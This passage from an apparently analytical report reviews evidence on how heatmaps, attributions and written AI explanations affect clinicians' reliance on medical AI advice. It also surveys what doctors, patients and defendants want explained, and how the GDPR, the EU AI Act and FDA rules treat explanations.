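Still, other evidence suggests that doctors often ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who made their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 points, and failing to use it was a more common and more serious problem than trusting it too much. An explanation that persuades doctors to accept correct advice could therefore be useful, if the model is accurate and something else catches its errors.

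An annotation that shows where the bleeding is can help a doctor find a lesion even if it is not an attribution, meaning it does not show what the model relied on. Doctors who are less used to reading the images may gain the most from such help. In an earlier study by Gaube's group, annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved diagnoses by emergency and internal medicine physicians, but not by radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

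Some studies with positive results did not test the effect of wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

### When the advice is wrong

In a recent study, heatmaps roughly halved radiologists' over-reliance on AI advice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: once alone, once with AI advice, and once with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like the one radiologists use to grade suspicious findings.

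When the altered advice came before the radiologist's own reading, it led to a wrong decision in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. When it came afterwards, radiologists abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them. The least experienced readers improved most, with their rate of wrong decisions falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first.

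Jabbour's study tested a different kind of error, which may explain why this result seems to contradict it. Jabbour's team showed clinicians the output of biased models, with heatmaps of what those models had used. Pesapane's team altered the recommendation after the network had produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered network, they would have matched the original recommendation and clashed with the false one, giving the radiologists a clue that something was wrong. That clue is missing when a network makes its own mistake, because the same faulty calculation produces both the answer and the map. The heatmap session also always came last, and with only six readers, one or two could have shifted the averages considerably.

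Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a network that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants, all radiographers or students, judged each image and could change their minds first after seeing a heatmap and again after seeing the network's diagnosis. The feedback helped them when the network was right but not when it was wrong, and it did not help students with images that showed an injury or disease. Each participant saw only three examinations, too few to show much about how any one person learns to use heatmaps.

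Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI, and the model was right about 10 of them. Each participant received one of four kinds of advice, assigned at random. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

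| Advice | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of advice that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow the model. Overall accuracy still rose because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects in the heatmap row held for other models, a model that was right less than about 62% of the time would make people's decisions worse.

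The heatmap made very little difference. Over 12 images, people gained about 0.64 correct answers with heatmaps and about 0.57 with only the model's answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. But when the model was wrong, written explanations caused significantly more harm than the answer alone.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The doctors' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and the advice raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, but this is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the doctors resisted it, because accuracy had little room to fall and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not have lowered it. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the model more often, which is better evidence that experience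 protects against wrong advice.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. That is true on average, but the largest difference, 8.1 points between the prediction alone and a written explanation, was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that no explanation clearly improved on the prediction alone.

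When the model was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. A hospital can therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the suggestion, which requires no change to the model.

### Written explanations from language models

Written explanations are easier to read than heatmaps, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer. Experiments can still measure how they affect decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, either as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step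 reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

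Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table gives reason to doubt this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. The advice also differed, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly in that format and 15 in the single-diagnosis format. That one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups' averages.

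The researchers checked for this in two ways. The step-by-step group still did better than the other two after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. This second check discards the cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so it does not prove that the reasoning was useless. A future trial could isolate the effect of the explanation by giving every group the same diagnosis and varying only the text around it.

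The ranked list led to by far the most over-reliance, even though doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, with either no explanation or one of three kinds. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but text and heatmaps complemented each other, so a hospital that wants to use written explanations should test them together with heatmaps.

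### The quality of the evidence

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models, and 37 of these used attribution methods. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers graded 31 studies as at high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low (these add up to 52, not 51). They automatically graded any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

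Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, the review counts 23 as positive. That figure probably overstates what explanations contribute. The review cites the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although it says elsewhere that the heatmaps added nothing significant to the predictions. In one of the negative studies, which took place in actual clinical work rather than a simulation, emergency physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps did not change their diagnoses.

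Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept a wrong answer. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the model's answers even in cases where those answers were deliberately wrong. Both studies that found a benefit had added features to counter over-reliance, such as presenting the case for and against a diagnosis. This suggests that people need a reason to question the model, and a heatmap for its top answer does not give them one.

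### Judges, police officers and face examiners

There is much less evidence outside medicine. No experiment on the scale of Jabbour's appears to have given judges, police officers or face examiners a deliberately biased model, with and without attributions. There is also little evidence about lay people who use risk scores. The closest substitutes are Xu and colleagues' study of lay people and moles, and the earlier experiment with the defective dog-breed classifier.

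It is hard to say which medical results would carry over to the courts. A doctor can compare the model's answer with the X-ray, but a judge cannot tell by looking at a defendant whether that person will reoffend. In this respect a judge with a risk score is closer to Xu and colleagues' lay participants than to a radiologist. But a judge hears lawyers argue both sides, and a defence lawyer has an incentive to challenge a score if an attribution shows that it rests on weak grounds.

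Researchers running an experiment with judges would also struggle to define a correct decision. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers could ask judges to predict whether past defendants reoffended after release, but released defendants are not typical of all defendants.

Face comparison is much easier to study, because researchers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. They could mix false matches from searches of a very large database with true matches, and randomly assign some examiners to see an attribution map as well as the similarity score. Counting how often each group accepts false matches and rejects true ones would fill in the same four cells as the table of 100 scans. A second random split could test whether examiners make fewer errors when they compare the faces before seeing the software's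 score.

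## What each audience says it needs

Interviews and surveys record what people want to know before they rely on a model or accept its result, while experiments measure how explanations affect people's decisions. Developers can learn from the interview and survey answers which explanations people are likely to read, but a popular explanation may still fail to improve decisions.

### Doctors and nurses

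Clinicians in some early interviews favoured attribution. In 2019 Tonekaboni and colleagues asked ten clinicians who were familiar with AI tools which explanations served them best. The clinicians valued feature importance scores because these drew attention to the patient characteristics behind a prediction. They found similar past cases less helpful, since the choice of cases depends on how the developer defines similarity. Other doctors wanted to know about the tool as a whole. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study of prostate cancer diagnosis in which pathologists asked how conservative the tool's decisions were and what data it had learned from.

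In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) found that requests for information were mostly about the tool as a whole. She interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in healthcare, asking what information clinicians received about models and what they wanted. She then showed everyone three documents about the same model: a summary for developers, a label modelled on the fact boxes for medicines, and a completed checklist for reporting prediction models in journals.

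Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer would suit a patient at stage N2. Mingels describes doctors who used a tool called INFLUENCE to guide the first treatment of breast cancer, although its developers had designed it to predict recurrence in patients who had already finished treatment. The resulting recommendations were inadequate. An attribution might not have exposed the mistake, because the tool could have relied on sensible features and still been wrong for these patients.

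The clinicians also found the AUC hard to use and preferred error rates at the threshold where they would have to act. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model would give 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct. In a clinic where half the patients have it, more than four in five would be correct. The AUC could be the same in both clinics, and so could the heatmap for any one patient.

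The AI experts and the clinicians both wanted clear warnings about when not to use a model, but they disagreed about how to enforce them. The AI experts thought it safest for the software to block the model's use for patients outside its intended range. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80.

All three documents described the model in general and did not explain individual predictions, so these findings do not show that the clinicians would have rejected attributions. The clinicians who took part may also have been unusually interested in AI, since 18 of the 26 invited declined, eight of them for lack of time.

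Mingels and Penders (2026) later reanalysed the same 16 interviews, so their study adds no new participants. They concluded that clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a model's errors.

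Doctors may also want AI explanations for legal protection. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that doctors can order extra tests or refer patients to specialists to guard against negligence claims, and that there is little research on how legal risk affects what they need from an AI explanation.

### Ruling out other diagnoses

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), doctors writing their own explanations of cases often explained why they had excluded other diagnoses. They said they would rather not use the AI's explanations to present a case to a colleague. In follow-up interviews, they also asked for information about the quality of the prediction and the explanation.

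An ordinary attribution explains the score for one diagnosis, but not the scores for the alternatives. A developer can partly fix this by explaining the difference between two scores. Because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, this only requires subtracting one set of attributions from the other, provided both use the same baseline. Suppose breathlessness adds 0.2 to the scores for both pneumonia and heart failure, while fever adds 0.3 to the score for pneumonia only. After subtraction, the attribution is 0 for breathlessness and 0.3 for fever. The doctor can then see that the model uses fever to separate the two diagnoses, but not whether it is right to do so.

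### Three explanations of the same model

Clinicians gave attribution the best ratings when Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared it directly with two alternatives. The study used a deep network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, 39 US nurses and physicians saw three explanations in random order:

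- An attribution, computed with Integrated Gradients.
- A counterfactual, showing which readings would have to change for the patient to leave the highest-risk 5%.
- A rule, listing conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group.

The first three rows of the table give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. The last row gives the number of features the clinicians moved in their own top-five ranking.

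| Effect of the explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first. The differences in the table were statistically significant but small. At the end of the survey, the clinicians rated each kind of explanation in general. They again rated attribution highest, but its lead was statistically significant only for influence.

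Some of that influence may have come from the display. The attributions listed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other explanations, and a scored list of features closely resembles the ranking the clinicians had to make. A fairer comparison would have shown the same number of features in every explanation.

The study also did not test whether the clinicians understood the attributions correctly. The researchers rescaled the scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A feature that raised the risk by less than the average could therefore have a negative score, and a nurse might conclude that it lowered the risk.

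Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the few most important features. A short list is quicker to read, but its scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so a reader cannot tell how much is missing. A developer could solve this by keeping the original scores and adding a line for the total of all other features.

Eighteen clinicians wanted more than one kind of explanation at once. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

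Clinicians may also prefer attributions that come with an interpretation. In another experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery, and rated how strongly they agreed that they would like to use the system frequently. The average rating was 2.97 out of 5 with the result alone, 3.63 with SHAP scores, and 4.08 with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation, which added information that an attribution does not contain.

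### Patients and the public

Patients often ask who is responsible for a model before they ask how it works. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but wanted human oversight. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a study in which US adults chose between scenarios. They were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if it performed better, had regulatory approval and certification, used representative data and had a clinician present, none of which an attribution provides.

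Patients and doctors seem to prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms in a clinical scenario, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This fits the idea that an affected person wants to know what would change the result.

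Preferences also depend on the decision. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked people to rate explanations of a medical risk, a loan decision and a predicted arrival time. For the refused loan, a counterfactual about employment and income was among the most popular. For the risk of a heart condition, an explanation that contrasted the result with a different one worked well, but counterfactuals ranked second from last for being sufficient and understandable. An explanation that a lender's customers like may therefore not suit a hospital.

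In medicine, a counterfactual can be dangerous if the reader takes it as advice. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a counterfactual lowered a patient's predicted risk by changing several readings, including the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving. Turning down the oxygen would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient. The counterfactual correctly described the model, which had learned that very ill patients receive more oxygen. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out that many people in healthcare want causal explanations, which explainable AI methods often cannot provide. Attributions have the same problem, because a high attribution score for oxygen does not mean that oxygen is making the patient worse.

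Even a suitable explanation may not reach the patient in a usable form. Ankolekar (2026) reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with health information. A doctor can put the explanation in plainer terms, but Ankolekar warns that a doctor who has already deferred to the algorithm may just pass on its conclusion. A patient who asks "why?" may also be disputing the diagnosis, in which case a second opinion would help more than a heatmap.

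### Defendants, lawyers and regulators

Court cases are direct evidence of what some defendants want. Eric Loomis asked how COMPAS weighed its factors, which is close to asking for an attribution. Francisco Arteaga's lawyers requested thirteen items, of which only the facial marks and their weights resembled an attribution.

These requests are limited evidence of need. Lawyers ask for what they think a judge may order, and they may not know what would help, as Tybear Miles's lawyer admitted about the source code. Members of the public who were asked about police cameras would also have different concerns from a defendant, who has a particular match to challenge.

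Regulators depend on what developers can tell them. The AI experts in Mingels' interviews said that developers often describe a model's limitations too vaguely, and that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations are critical. A regulator who asks only for "known limitations" may therefore learn little. Regulators would do better to have clinicians and developers name the patients and uses the model is unsuitable for, and to require test results for the doubtful cases.

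Hospitals do some of this checking themselves. Interviews with 22 practitioners who help oversee radiology AI in the United States and Britain found that hospitals differed in resources and expertise, and that some clinicians did the work voluntarily. If patients rely on certification and doctors rely on institutions, both need the bodies responsible to be able to test a model properly.

| Audience | Question | Preferred information | Does an attribution supply it? |
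|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dutch clinicians (Mingels) | What would you like to know about a model? | Training population, useful error rates, limits of use | No |
| 39 US nurses and physicians (Brown and colleagues) | How do three explanations affect your trust and understanding? | Attribution, by a small margin | Yes |
| Doctors explaining cases (*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations*) | How would you explain this case, and what does the AI's explanation lack? | Reasons to exclude other diagnoses, quality of the prediction | Partly, if it compares two diagnoses |
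| Stand-ins for patients (*Doctors and Patients Differ*) | How satisfied are you with this explanation? | Counterfactuals, more than physicians | No |
| US adults (University of Michigan) | Which medical AI would you trust and choose? | Performance, approval, representative data, a clinician present | No |
| Arteaga's lawyers | What do you need to test the face match? | Mainly error rates, images and details of the search | Only a small part |

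### When preference and benefit diverge

People who want explanations from AI may still trust its wrong answers. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box drawn around the finding together with a written report. Yet across all the explanations tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

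Brown and colleagues could not test for this problem. The model rated all five of their patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they would look high-risk to a clinician. Increased trust was therefore reasonable in every case, but the same explanations might also have increased trust in a false alarm. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the decreases occurred when the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, which doctors ought to trust less.

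Counterfactuals can also be more popular than they are useful. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve their ability to predict what the system would do, compared with simpler explanations.

Clinicians' criteria can favour unfaithful explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians, seven of whom wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of the case. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". The researchers conclude that disagreement between explanations is not inherently a problem if the explanations are consistent with clinicians' reasoning.

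That conclusion is reasonable if two methods answer different questions about the model, but agreement with a doctor's reasoning shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Four of the clinicians did mention explanations that could reinforce or challenge their views, which is closer to what a safeguard requires.

Format can also affect preferences. Members of the public and medical students who compared SHAP with occlusion said they understood occlusion better and trusted it more. But occlusion clearly outperformed the SHAP charts only when it was presented as text, so the wording probably mattered more than the calculation.

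Using other people to stand in for patients is another source of error. Busch surveyed hospital patients for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, and Hellmich (2025) reports that those who rated their health worse were more likely to reject AI. Studies of healthy volunteers may therefore underestimate the objections of the people most affected. Doctors are also uncertain substitutes, since clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* were ambivalent about whether patients would want explainable AI. One said that explaining results to patients usually made them more anxious.

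Surveys are more useful for deciding how to present an explanation than for deciding whether it is faithful. They can show that a chart is confusing or a report is too long. Rahman and colleagues also found that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a tool, and less once they have seen that it is useful. A hospital could therefore offer detailed explanations during training and shorter ones on the ward, but it would still need to check the model for shortcuts even after doctors stopped reading the explanations.

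## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

A hospital, lender or police force can ignore what people want explained unless the law requires it to answer. European and American lawmakers have written separate rules for the person affected by a decision, the professional who makes it, the regulator who supervises the system and the court that hears a dispute. The main texts do not require feature attribution by name, so whether a heatmap or a list of scores is enough depends on the rule.

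### A refused phone contract

The leading European case on explanations for affected persons is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK this information. The agency had sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", but had not explained how it arrived at the score. A second Austrian court later saw clear signs that the information she did receive was also wrong.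 Her score suggested very good credit, but she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

CK could not get the 2019 ruling enforced, because the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who said that the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
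- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account. The value for each factor is close to an attribution. The Vienna court went further and asked the CJEU whether CK was entitled to know how much each input had influenced her rating.

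Without going through these items one by one, the CJEU ruled that a person in CK's position has a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that she can contest the decision. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation that told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

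A company also cannot withhold all information by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

### Whether an attribution would be enough

CK would have learned more from an attribution than from "equal weighting". Suppose an agency rates people from 0 to 100 on age, income and address, averages the three ratings and rejects anyone below 50. An applicant with ratings of 75, 60 and 9 scores 48. The three factors have equal weight, but the applicant can't tell from this why they were rejected. An attribution that compares them with a customer rated 60 on everything gives +5 points for age, 0 for income and −17 for address. The applicant can then see that the address caused the rejection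 and argue that it should not count.

With this formula, the applicant can also work out that an address rating of 15 would have been enough. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same inference can fail when SHAP or Integrated Gradients is used to explain a deep network. A lender that wants to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result should therefore run the model on that data and report the output.

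A counterfactual explanation may not be enough either. An applicant who learns that another €200 a month would have secured the loan still doesn't know whether the model also used her sex. According to the CJEU, the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used, so the lender should add a complete list of the inputs. It should also consider counterfactuals about things applicants can't change. An applicant can't act on being told that she would have been approved if she were ten years older, but it may be her best ground for challenging the decision.

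The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful to the model, which is a harder test for post-hoc explanations. The company chooses the method and the baseline, and may even use them to disguise a biased model. CK had no way to check what the agency told her. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets partly remedies this, because a court that receives the formula or model can ask an expert to test the explanation against it.

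A printout of several hundred attribution scores would probably fail the legal requirement for the same reason as a complex formula. A short list of scores, with a total for the rest, has a better chance of meeting it.

### When a person makes the final decision

CK's case concerned credit and a decision based solely on automated processing. In hospitals and courts, a doctor or judge usually makes the final decision, so this part of the GDPR may not apply.

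An earlier CJEU case, SCHUFA, makes the boundary less clear. In December 2023 the court held that a German credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A patient's lawyer could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff almost always follow a computer's triage score. The argument would be weaker against a radiologist who examines the X-ray before accepting the network's result. SCHUFA was about credit, so how far it applies to medicine is uncertain.

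Directive 2016/680, not the GDPR, applies when the police process data to investigate crime. Its right of access does not include information about the logic of an automated decision. Its preamble mentions an explanation among the safeguards for solely automated decisions, but a detective's decision to follow up a face match is not solely automated. A suspect therefore cannot simply rely on the ruling in CK's case.

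Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even when a person makes the decision with the help of AI. It covers decisions that have legal effects on someone, or affect them about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer (the body that uses the system under its own authority) for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

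An attribution cannot explain the system's role in a decision. A court would have to disclose whether the judge saw a risk score before or after forming a view, and how much the score counted, and the network has no record of either. An attribution is more useful for explaining the main elements of the decision when the decision closely follows the score. If a lender's employee nearly always accepts the model's answer, the features that lowered the applicant's score are probably the reasons for the refusal. But if a detective relied on a face match, a witness and a phone record, an attribution map would explain only the face match.

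Article 86 is limited to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes certain systems for:

- remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face
- assessing the risk that someone will commit an offence
- helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law
- assessing creditworthiness
- triage of emergency patients.

Most diagnostic networks count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices, rather than under this list. A patient whose X-ray a network has misread therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the system also falls under Annex III. This gap is striking because so much attribution research concerns medical images.

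EU or national law can restrict the right, for example to protect a police investigation. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent, so a person in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

### When the right begins

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed much of the EU's AI Act. The stated reasons included delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of the companies that make and use them.

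Article 86 is in a different chapter. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not change the dates of obligations it does not address. On this reading, people can already use the Article 86 right to an explanation.

Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that makes systems on the Annex III list high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk before then. An affected person could reply that the list has already been enacted and that Parliament chose not to postpone the Article 86 right.

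The amended Article 111 also favours the deployer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines "operator" to include deployers. Read literally, this rules out requests for an explanation under Article 86 about almost any system now in use. A court might still limit the exemption to design and certification, since its stated purpose in the amendment's preamble is to let companies keep selling an unchanged product. Until a court decides, anyone who makes such a request should expect a refusal.

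| Rule | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but disputable until December 2027 |
| Documentation, transparency and human oversight (Articles 11, 13 and 14) | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same three articles | Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties under the Act for older high-risk systems | Intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
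| Duties under the Act for older high-risk systems | All others | Only after a significant change in design |

The delay would weaken the right even if a court let people use it now. Hospitals and police forces often buy their software, and the maker does not yet have to supply the information needed to interpret the output. The deployer also does not yet have to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, so they may not know to ask for an explanation.

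Which systems count as high-risk is also unsettled. A company can conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though Annex III lists its use. The company must document that assessment, and the authorities can request it, but an affected person might have to dispute the classification before receiving any explanation. According to Kowalski (2026), the European Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026.

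The amendment left the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission had separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including new wording for its article on automated decisions. The new wording could affect who benefits from the ruling in CK's case.

### What a maker owes to doctors and police officers

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider, or maker, of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and the data it learned from. They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable".

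This wording does not clearly require a company to provide attributions. Providing only attributions would certainly not meet the requirements, because the required information is much closer to what the Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews asked for than to anything an attribution provides.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools, which would include attribution, as one thing to take into account when reading an output.

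These aims can conflict, because an explanation that helps people interpret the output can also increase automation bias. Written explanations increased it in Xu and colleagues' experiment, while heatmaps reduced it in Pesapane's study of mammograms. The provider should therefore test the explanation with the intended users, including on cases where the model is wrong, before citing it as an oversight measure.

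For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt the police on the grounds that this check is disproportionate, which weakens the rule where a false match can lead to an arrest.

The 2026 amendment also relaxed the duty to train staff. Deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This matters for attribution because, as Jabbour's experiment suggested, doctors can notice a warning sign in a heatmap only if they know how to read it.

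Diagnostic networks may face lighter requirements than other high-risk systems. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit for products in Annex I. It may limit a requirement only where product law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, so it will have to decide whether medical device law helps doctors interpret outputs at least as well as those articles do.

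### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. Congress exempted some of this software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exemption.

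Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from classification as a medical device. The first excludes software intended to analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A network that analyses chest X-rays is therefore a medical device, however well its outputs can be explained. Programs that work from information such as diagnoses and laboratory results can qualify for the exemption.

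The fourth criterion concerns explanation. In the statutory wording that the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The National Law Review lists what the FDA recommends for this purpose:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information the software needs as input
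- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm
- relevant facts about the patient, including what is known and unknown.

An attribution could contribute to the last item. If lactate adds four points to a patient's risk score, the doctor can check that the laboratory result is correct and recent. But the doctor cannot tell from the four points whether lactate deserves that much weight, or whether the model works for patients like this one. For that, the doctor needs the validation results or an independent clinical reason to agree. A doctor who can see only how the model weighed the evidence has not independently reviewed its output.

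The test may also encourage explanations that are plausible, whether or not they are faithful. A company that concludes doctors can review its software's recommendations can treat the software as exempt from the FDA's review of devices before sale. No regulator then checks beforehand whether the explanation is faithful, though the FDA can object later if it disagrees that the software is exempt.

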